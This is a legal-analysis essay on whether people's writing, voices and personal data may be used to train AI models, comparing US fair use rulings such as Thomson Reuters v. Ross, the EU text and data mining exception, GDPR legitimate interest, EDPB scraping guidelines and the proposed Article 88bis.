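The lower courts had refused her damages. Earlier rulings let relatives stop serious distortions of a dead person's image but not claim money, because a dead person could not suffer harm that money could compensate. The BGH divided the right into a part that protects dignity and reputation, which stays with the person and cannot be inherited, and a part with financial value, which passes to the heirs. The heirs must respect what the dead person wanted or would have wanted. They can claim damages even if the intrusion was not serious, based on their actual loss, a reasonable licence fee or the other side's profits. The judges suggested that the financial part should not be protected for longer than the non-commercial interests, and pointed to a ten-year period in the law on pictures. They left open whether a living person could transfer the financial part.

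Critics feared that inheritable rights would turn personality into merchandise. The judges took the concern seriously but replied that companies were already selling personality. If heirs could only ask a court to stop the sales, a company could finish selling its mugs before the heirs found out. The musical was not at risk, because an artistic work about Dietrich could use her name and picture in its own advertising. The daughter also won a later case over an advertisement that, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, featured someone dressed like Dietrich, so the right could cover an imitation as well as a photograph.

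### Which kind of right is data protection?

Pearce argues that the EU has never settled whether data protection is a property right or a personality right. The Charter, the legislation and the European courts have not expressly classified it as either, and he finds flaws in the scholarly arguments for both.

The case for property, which Pearce takes mainly from the legal writer Jacob Victor, is that a person's rights follow her data. Much like an owner, she can claim compensation and demand erasure from later holders as well as from the company that first collected the data. Pearce replies that companies may often use personal data without consent, so the person lacks an owner's exclusive control. He also thinks personal data is too broad a category to be owned. The fact that a man walked down a certain street on a Saturday morning is personal data, but he can hardly own what every passer-by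 saw.

Bart van der Sloot, a privacy scholar, makes the case for personality by arguing that the European Court of Human Rights turned the right to private life from a protection against interference into a right to develop one's identity, and that data protection changed in a similar way. Pearce objects that Estonia and Bulgaria have let heirs exercise some data protection rights, whereas personality rights traditionally end at death. He also objects that the GDPR compensates people for financial loss, which he associates with property.

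Pearce is right that no official source has settled the question, but his objections to the personality view are not very strong. The Dietrich ruling let an heir recover money under a personality right, and the GDPR leaves the data of dead people to national law. His objection to the property view is also too strict. Copyright owners lack complete control too, because the law allows some uses without their permission, yet copyright is widely accepted as property.

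Pearce tentatively proposes a third category, which American courts call "quasi-property". It gives someone a limited power to exclude others that depends on their relationship and how they deal with each other. He sees a parallel in the GDPR, which places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. But a company can become a controller just by scraping a blog. If that counts as a relationship, the narrator has a relationship with every developer that copies her posts, and her right looks much like a right against strangers.

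Pearce worries that a right nobody can classify will be hard to apply. Lawmakers can settle many practical questions without classifying it, such as whether heirs may ask for erasure. The classification could matter more in cases the rules don't cover, for example if a developer trains a model on the narrator's blog and then publishes the weights. A court that thought her right followed the data would ask whether the blog was still in the model, while a court that thought the right protected her would ask what the model could still reveal about her or do to her.

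## Permission to train under copyright

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and a developer cannot train a model on a novel without first copying the novel. A court can therefore apply copyright without deciding what information the trained model contains about anyone. If the owner has not granted a licence, the developer needs an exception. In the United States this is usually fair use, which the developer has to prove. In the European Union it is usually the text and data mining exception, which allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has reserved that use.

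An author's control over training therefore depends on the copying that computers do to process text. A student who borrows a novel and learns from its style copies nothing and needs no permission. A developer has to copy the text into a computer, and the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction" of their works, so authors may have a claim against developers who train on their books. Developers often argue that courts should treat training like human learning, and one American judge has largely agreed.

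### The four fair use factors

US courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which favours the copier. In 2023 the Supreme Court sided on this factor with a photographer whose picture of the musician Prince Andy Warhol had turned into a silkscreen. Warhol's foundation had licensed the silkscreen to a magazine, which was much the same use as the photographer made of her picture.
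2. The nature of the work. Creative works such as novels get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the copier took, compared with the whole and with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Barry Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025) notes that the first and fourth fair use factors weigh most heavily. Training on the narrator's novel would copy all of a creative work, so the second and third factors would probably count against the developer. The outcome would depend mostly on why the developer used the novel and whether the model hurt the novel's sales.

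### A search engine trained on legal summaries

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross Intelligence ran a legal search engine. Lawyers typed questions in plain language, and the engine answered with relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which have no copyright, without writing any text of its own.

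Ross competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write "headnotes", which each summarize one legal point in an opinion and link to the passage it comes from.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos to train its engine to match legal questions with the passages that answer them. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because this was an easy way to write them. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the engine learned partly from the judgment of Westlaw's editors.

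Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its service the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the federal trial court for the District of Delaware, revised his 2023 opinion and ruled without a trial that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross's own expert had found 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed significantly from the judicial opinions. Bibas checked these and kept the ones where no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

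The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

#### Were the headnotes original?

Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the court opinions to have their own copyright. Thomson Reuters does give its editors little freedom, telling them to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language. But copyright requires very little originality. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges thought the editors met this requirement by choosing which point to cover, which facts to include and how to make the summary clear on its own.

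Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that favours wide access to written works, thinks this protects too much. Under US law nobody can own a fact, and when a fact can be stated in only a few ways, the wording is free to use too, a rule known as merger. Bibas had held that there were many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) replied that the headnotes the group could see consisted of text copied from judges and some basic paraphrase. After the appeal, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) accused the judges of getting merger wrong again and doing fair use a disservice.

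The criticism is strongest for headnotes that repeat a judge's words exactly, but the Third Circuit did not rule on those because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy. Ross's expert had found that their wording differed significantly from the opinions, so there was clearly more than one way to state the points. It is harder to say whether there were enough ways to avoid merger. The group's broader worry is reasonable, since a company that owns many short statements of the law could make the law harder to use.

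#### Purpose and market harm

Ross also argued that its purpose was new because, unlike Westlaw, it never showed the headnotes to customers and used them only to train its engine. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they looked at what the training was for, and both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

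American courts had often allowed copying that the public never saw, as when Google scanned whole libraries to build a search tool for books. The law professor Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) found little in Bibas's ruling to explain why Ross should be treated differently. The Third Circuit explained the difference more fully, reasoning that Google's tool had a different purpose from reading and could send readers to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw.

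The judges also distinguished earlier software cases, in which programmers had to copy code to make programs work together. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker.

This also affected the third fair use factor. The law firm Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* records that Ross had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and that Bibas had counted this factor in Ross's favour. The appeal judges disagreed. They treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had needed none of them.

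The evidence of market harm was unusually clear. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices and won some of Westlaw's law-firm customers. At the hearing, Ross conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*.

Ross had relied heavily on a case that the same appeals court decided in April 2026. UpCodes, which runs a database of building codes, had published whole technical standards that lawmakers had made part of the law. It did not have permission from the non-profit that wrote them. Stanford's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* summarises the trial judge's view that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, because it gave the public access to the law and the effect on the standards' market was unclear. The Third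 Circuit let that result stand. UpCodes copied more of each work than most AI developers show to users, yet it did better than Ross because its purpose was different and nobody had proved that it took the non-profit's customers.

### What the ruling means for generative models

The judges stressed that Ross's engine did not generate text. Thomson Reuters had asked them to keep the decision narrow. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it accepted that AI companies' copying might be fair in other circumstances. The ruling binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while many of the lawsuits against AI developers are in California and New York.

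Lawyers still expect to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published a commentary titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

The court's refusal in *Ross* to treat training as a purpose in itself is the part of the decision most likely to carry over to other cases. Suppose a developer trains a model on audiobooks and sells it to publishers as a cheaper way to make audiobooks. The developer could say that it only wanted to teach the model about speech, but a court that followed *Ross* would notice that the product does the narrator's job. A general assistant is harder to classify because it might use what it learned from a novel to draft a business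 letter for one customer and a rival novel for another.

The point about ease may matter less when a developer trains on modern books. Ross had a free substitute for the headnotes, whereas the developer can argue that no free collection matches modern books in range and quality. Authors would reply that the developer could have bought licences. If a court accepted that reply, a use could count as unnecessary simply because the owner was willing to sell a licence, and fair use would cover little.

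### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training generative models on books was fair use in the cases before them, but they gave very different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent library and chose books from it for training.

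Judge William Alsup looked at each use separately. He found the training highly transformative because Anthropic was trying to make a model that wrote new text. He compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had paid for. Keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic might later train on some of them. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

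*Kadrey v. Meta* was decided two days later. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloading as part of the same use, because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them. He ruled for Meta but warned that he had not found its training lawful in general. He wrote that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered the evidence for the right one.

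The factors came out as follows:

| Use | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*: training on headnotes | Owner | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | Not fair |
| *Bartz*: training on books | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer | Fair |
| *Bartz*: keeping pirated books | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors | Not fair |
| *Kadrey*: training on books | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Fair |

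In each case, the judge weighed the amount copied according to the purpose of the copying. Anthropic and Meta copied entire books, but both judges thought that a transformative purpose required it. Ross copied a tiny share of Westlaw and lost on the same factor because its purpose was not new. Proving that a developer copied every word therefore helps an author little unless she can also show that the developer's purpose resembles her own.

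### The dispute over market dilution

Chhabria considered three ways in which Llama might harm the authors' sales. First, it might reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words from any of them. Second, the authors might lose fees for licensing books as training data. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to charge one. Alsup also rejected it, but Bibas had counted harm to a possible market for data to train legal AI against Ross.

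Chhabria thought the third kind of harm, called market dilution, could often decide a case. A model can help people produce huge numbers of competing books quickly. Even if none of these books copied a sentence from the originals, together they could take readers away from human authors. Chhabria doubted that this would do much damage to Agatha Christie's sales but thought it could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. The thirteen authors had barely argued the point, though, and offered no meaningful evidence for it.

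Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to more competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria objected that teaching children to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless books with very little effort. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a view close to Chhabria's a month earlier, while acknowledging that the theory was new.

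Each judge has a point. The law requires courts to consider how the use affects the market, and large numbers of cheap substitutes plainly affect it. But copyright has always let people write in another author's genre or style. If courts can count lawful books as harm, an author gets some protection against competition she could not otherwise prevent.

An author would also struggle to prove that the training caused the flood, because removing one novel from the training set would hardly change the model. Courts can get round this by asking what would happen if every developer copied books in the same way, a question the Supreme Court has long told them to consider. Even then, they should compare the model with one trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If that model could also write passable thrillers, the unlicensed copying caused only part of the damage. As models improve,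 the flood may grow, but developers may also become better able to produce it without copying any particular author.

*Ross* does not settle the dispute, because Ross built a direct replacement for a single product and Thomson Reuters could point to customers who had switched, which a novelist will rarely be able to do. Trial rulings do not bind other judges, and neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* had been through an appeal by the end of September 2026. *Ross* was the first AI training case that any US appeals court had heard.

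### The European exception

Judges have much less to weigh under EU law. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. Commercial companies can rely on it without paying. Owners can opt out by reserving their works, which they must do in a machine-readable form for works online, but those who do nothing have in effect given permission.

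Legislators adopted this rule before chatbots were widely used, and many authors deny that it covers generative AI. They argue that mining extracts information about texts, while a generative model learns to produce texts that compete with the originals.

Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after its chatbot summarised an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright applied to the chatbot's answers and to training. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the judges on 3 November 2026 not to answer the training questions. He is one of the court's Advocates General, senior lawyers who give independent opinions before the judges decide. He considered the training questions hypothetical and inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained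 its Gemini models on Like Company's articles.

He addressed them anyway, in case the judges disagreed, and warned that some of his views were provisional. In his view, training involves reproducing protected works, but it generally falls within the text and data mining exception, given the exception's wording, context and purpose.

Szpunar then checked this reading against the "three-step test", a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. He thought training passed each step.

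The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives his reading some support by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4. That requirement would make little sense if the exception did not apply to training. The argument about competing texts fits the second and third steps of the test better, and it resembles Chhabria's concern about dilution. In Europe, though, the owner can respond by reserving her work before anyone trains on it, which American authors cannot do. The exception also covers only works the developer can lawfully access, so a developer that took the narrator's novel from a pirate library would probably have trouble relying on it.

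Szpunar thought the chatbot's answers raised an unresolved legal question. The chatbot searched the web before answering, so Like Company's articles had presumably helped to produce the answers. He considered this an online use of a press publication, which could fall under press publishers' separate EU right. Like Company could see its article in an answer but could not show that Google had trained on it. Many authors will face the same difficulty, and a right to refuse training is hard to use without evidence that it happened.

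Szpunar's opinion is influential but is not law. The Court of Justice normally rules some months after an opinion and does not have to follow it.

### People without a claim

Szpunar remarked that AI's consequences are so wide that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of them. Even if authors won every argument about fair use, the people copyright doesn't cover would gain nothing.

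Permission under copyright leaves out the people a text describes, such as a friend whose illness a blogger mentions. Even the blogger has control only over her wording. A developer might use one model to restate the facts from thousands of blogs in new words, then train a second model on the result. The blogger could object to the initial copying of her posts, but she would have a much weaker case against the second model, although it might contain just as much information about her.

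Copyright arises automatically and does not depend on quality, so a thoughtful forum post probably qualifies. A short remark such as "same here, took me months to recover" probably doesn't, though it may reveal more about the writer's health than a long essay would. The owner of an American work must register it before suing in the United States, and few people register their posts. The narrator's chats with her AI assistant may also contain original writing, but the terms of such services usually give the provider a licence to use it.

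Copyright covers a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. An audio developer that copied the narrator's audiobook might be liable to the producer. But under US law, a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one doesn't infringe the old recording's copyright. A model that spoke in her voice without reproducing the recording would therefore fall largely outside that copyright.

US law normally treats an employer as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, so some people who write protected work have no say in whether it is used to train AI. Westlaw's editors made the choices that gave the headnotes their "creative spark", but Thomson Reuters owned the copyright, brought the lawsuit and trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

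Freelance authors can end up in a similar position by contract. If the narrator assigned the copyright in her novel to her publisher in return for royalties, she may still be able to sue an infringer in the United States. But she can't stop the publisher from licensing the book for training unless the contract says otherwise. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, agreed to give Microsoft access to some of its content for AI, and some academics complained that nobody had asked them. The narrator's moral rights would not help her, because they give her no general power to refuse copying.

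## Permission to train under data protection law

The friend whose illness the narrator mentioned on her blog has a claim under the GDPR, though not under copyright. If readers could work out who the friend is, the post is personal data about her, and a developer needs a legal basis to scrape it. The friend's consent is only one possible basis.

### Why the right does not depend on consent

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data if the person consents, the law or a contract with that person requires it, someone's life is at stake, the company is carrying out a public task, or it has a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh.

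European law requires each use of personal data to be justified, and consent is one way to justify it. A right based on personhood can allow some uses without consent because a person cannot have complete control over information about her. The German census judges pointed out that such information usually comes from her dealings with others. If every use needed consent, a dishonest builder could stop a customer from posting a review about him.

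Consent would also be hard to obtain for scraping. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB reasons that a developer has no direct relationship with the people in its data and usually can't identify them all beforehand. It also does not treat silence as consent, so a person who puts her data on a public page has not agreed to scraping, even if the site has no robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. Under EU copyright law, by contrast, an author who does not reserve her rights has in effect given permission.

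Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this basis, which became final on 10 November 2026, warn companies not to choose this basis automatically because it seems less demanding than the others. A company has to assess and document three conditions before it starts:

1. The company or someone else is pursuing a legitimate interest.
2. It needs the personal data for that interest.
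3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence.

### How the test applies to scraping

Few developers will fail the first condition. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB has accepted that building a chatbot or a fraud detector can qualify. If the uses of a general-purpose model are still undecided, the developer can describe its own broader aim, such as selling a product or doing research.

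The second condition is stricter as written. A developer must show that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Such methods might include collecting from fewer sites, replacing names with codes, or using synthetic (computer-generated) data. But a developer can usually reply that less data makes a worse model, so the alternative is not equally effective. The EDPB accepts that data minimisation, the GDPR rule against using more personal data than necessary, does not forbid training on very large amounts. The condition will therefore have little effect unless regulators ask for evidence, such as a comparison with a model trained on filtered data.

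Most disputes are about the third condition, known as the balancing test. On the person's side, the EDPB counts her interest in controlling her data, the risk of deepfakes, and the chance that people will censor themselves if they feel watched. These concerns carry more weight when the data are more sensitive, or when collection is indiscriminate, because it then affects more people and reaches further back in time.

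Her reasonable expectations also matter. Someone who publishes information publicly is generally more likely to expect others to use it. This counts against the narrator but not against her friend, who published nothing. A user of a site that blocks scrapers and promises not to allow AI training can't reasonably expect a developer to scrape it anyway.

This part of the test is somewhat circular. The EDPB notes that people may now know that others collect and reuse what they post online. If so, developers weaken people's claims by scraping so much that the practice becomes widely known. The EDPB limits this effect by adding that people cannot be assumed to expect every company to use every kind of data in every way. It also doesn't consider telling people about a use enough to make them expect it.

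A developer that fails the balancing test can add safeguards and repeat the test, but the safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, the developer could publish an up-to-date list of scraped sites or let people object before collection starts.

Two of the EDPB's examples show how much the safeguards matter. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the recordings or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. The narrator could use that example against a developer that cloned her voice. In the other example, the developer of a text model would generally be able to rely on legitimate interest. It uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves, leaves out copyright works whose owners have objected to mining, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, names its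 sources and helps people to use their rights.

The second example makes property relevant to the data protection test, because respecting authors' reservations helps the developer justify its use of personal data. The example would still not cover the blog post about the friend, because she did not make that information public.

### Excluded sites, notices and sensitive data

The EDPB expects developers to decide what data they need before they scrape. They should filter out data such as bank transactions and locations where these are unnecessary. They should also skip sites that are used mainly by children or that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out. During and after collection, they should remove items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. The narrator could block crawlers from her own blog, but her friend would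 have to rely on her to do it.

A company that obtains personal data indirectly must normally tell the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives two examples. A developer that scrapes up to twenty years of forum and social media posts, with no direct identifiers and covering perhaps millions of people, may publish a general notice instead of contacting each person. A developer that takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

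The exemption is therefore easier to claim for a wider crawl. The crawl's breadth counts against the developer in the balancing test, but it also makes the people whose data is collected less likely to hear about it. The public notice must list the sources as fully as possible, and the EDPB recommends a searchable list of web addresses. The narrator could then look up her blog, but her friend would have to know about the post to do the same.

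Training on health data also requires one of the GDPR's specific exceptions. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It may apply to the narrator's account of her own illness, but it can't apply to her account of her friend's illness.

For sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, the EDPB borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The judges applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which meant checking results when someone asked. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may help a developer if four conditions hold:

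- its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally;
- it cannot readily tell how much it has collected;
- it takes proper steps to keep such data from spreading.

The developer has to filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any that it finds afterwards, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and monitor the model's outputs.

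A search engine can remove a link when the friend complains, but the EDPB concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this admission but argues that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to the limits it acknowledges. The criticism is fair, though it doesn't follow that the requirements should be looser. A developer's inability to find or remove the friend's diagnosis could equally be a reason not to collect it.

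The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says they do not resolve a basic tension between large-scale training and a law built around individuals. The guidelines cover only private companies that scrape other people's sites. A company that trains on its own users' posts or chats has to meet the same legal test, but without this guidance.

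### When training had no legal basis

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, considers the consequences of training a model unlawfully. The consequences depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data, which is disputed.

If a developer unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data and then runs the model itself, regulators must decide case by case whether the breach makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for that use, the breach counts against the developer in the balancing test.

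If a hospital buys the model instead, it has its own responsibility to check how the developer trained it, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. Buyers can thus put pressure on developers that never deal with the people whose data they use.

If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach in training does not make that operation unlawful. The GDPR would still apply to any new personal data that users typed in. Regulators could also punish the original training, for example with fines or orders to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model.

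The EDPB's approach gives developers a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. A developer that won this argument might pay a fine and keep its product, and the people whose data it had used would gain little. But treating every unlawfully trained model as permanently unusable would hurt hospitals and other buyers that had done nothing wrong. The judges in Moore's case had a similar worry about laboratories that received his cells.

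### Meta's public posts

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer organisation for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before it was due to start.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI. They also found the data necessary, because Meta had no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive. This reasoning makes the necessity condition easy to meet.

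In the balancing test, the judges relied on several facts about Meta's plan. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. It had told users about the plan, and they could either object or make their posts private. It also said it would remove direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. The judges recognised that people who had posted before mid-2024 could not have expected this use, but they did not think this was enough to change the outcome.

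They expected the posts to contain some sensitive data. Like the EDPB a year later, they drew on *GC and Others* and reasoned that the prohibition on using other people's sensitive data would apply once the person concerned asked for removal. They also rejected a claim that Meta was unlawfully combining data from two of its services.

The ruling followed a quick examination in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't settle the law for other courts. The main weakness in its reasoning concerns people like the narrator's friend. A Facebook user could make her own posts private, but someone who appeared in another user's public post could not make that post private. She might not have an account or know that the post existed.

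### Italy's fine and Ireland's supervision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also faulted OpenAI for informing users poorly, lacking age checks and failing to report a data breach to it. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

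The annulment removes Europe's best-known penalty for training a chatbot on personal data. It does not show that OpenAI had a valid legal basis, any more than *Kadrey* showed that Meta's training on books was lawful in general. OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the Garante passed the file to the Irish regulator to deal with any violations that might be continuing.

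Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' public posts. William Fry's *Firm but Fair* notes that the commission had never used this power before. X agreed to suspend its use of the data and later made that commitment permanent. In April 2025 the commission also opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

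Much of the Data Protection Commission's work is less public. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with officials before launch. The regulator keeps this process separate from its formal inquiries and uses it to change a product's design before the company starts processing data. By May 2026, AI accounted for 25% of the regulator's dealings with companies, and generative products made up 79% of that share, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

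Early advice from officials suits AI training well because data is hard to remove later. A company might drop a risky source before a crawl, and thousands of people would benefit without having to complain. But the people whose data is involved do not take part in these discussions and may never know what the company offered or what the officials accepted. An author who sues over copyright at least chooses which arguments to make.

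### Article 88bis

The European Commission tried to settle the uncertainty about legitimate interest in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU technology law, included a new GDPR article, 88c, confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI.

The law firm Noerr supported the idea in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* because companies faced legal uncertainty and found consent barely workable. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, data protection authorities considered the article unnecessary in a joint opinion adopted in February 2026. If legislators kept it, the authorities wanted more transparency and more clarity about the balancing test and the right to object.

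The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first opposed the article and then adopted a version of it. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it. The next month's compromise also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft contained the article again, as Article 88bis. The governments agreed their position on 21 October.

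According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the new article allows a company to use personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR. The balancing test remains because the new article refers to Article 6. Cornelißen notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but that its use has been legally disputed. The new article would settle that dispute in the developers' favour.

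The Council's text also contains a narrow exception for sensitive data. Developers may not collect such data deliberately and must delete any they find. If deletion isn't technically possible, they must stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching anyone else. The EDPB reaches a similar result in its draft guidelines, though only by analogy with search engines. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that developers want an exception in the law itself because the present prohibition, read strictly, could make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

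The privacy group noyb opposes the change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they used data "in the context of AI", including chats and posts from decades ago. It also thinks the Council's safeguards add nothing, because the duties they mention already exist.

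The charge is partly overstated. If the article keeps the balancing test, a developer can still fail it, and a regulator could still forbid the voice generator in the EDPB's example. But courts might read the new article as a sign that legislators consider AI training valuable, and give the developer's interests more weight. The European teachers' unions made this argument about the leaked draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (ETUCE, 2026), warning that it could create a presumption in favour of companies.

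The unions also objected that the leaked text omitted safeguards in the Commission's version, including an exclusion for children and specific protections on data minimisation, transparency and objection. The general GDPR rules on these matters would still apply. The final Council text mentions the right to object, and Cornelißen understands it to cover AI processing on any legal basis, which would go further than the present GDPR. If he is right, that safeguard is not quite as empty as noyb suggests.

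Supporters make an economic case. Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the whole package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This argument has some force for a small European developer that cannot afford years of litigation over its legal basis. noyb replies that the main winners would be large American companies, which already have the most data and money. A clearer rule could help small companies while helping the largest ones more.

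Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. They were not necessarily voting against Article 88bis. The German government's complaints included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and in September noyb had published a German proposal that it considered a major loosening of the rules for AI companies.

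The article is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site. In June 2026, the civil liberties group Liberties thought Parliament might be more willing than the Council to cut protections. The Council has since moved towards the Commission's position, so Parliament could end up favouring either more or fewer cuts than the Council.

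### An American bill that requires consent

In July 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. The bill would let people sue a company that used their "covered data" without their express prior consent, and it explicitly covers using such data to train generative AI.

Covered data include personal information, such as identifiers, location and biometric data, and copyrighted material that an individual generated, even if the copyright is unregistered. The narrator could therefore bring the same kind of claim for her novel, her blog and her voice. The bill does not require her to establish whether her right rests on ownership or personhood.

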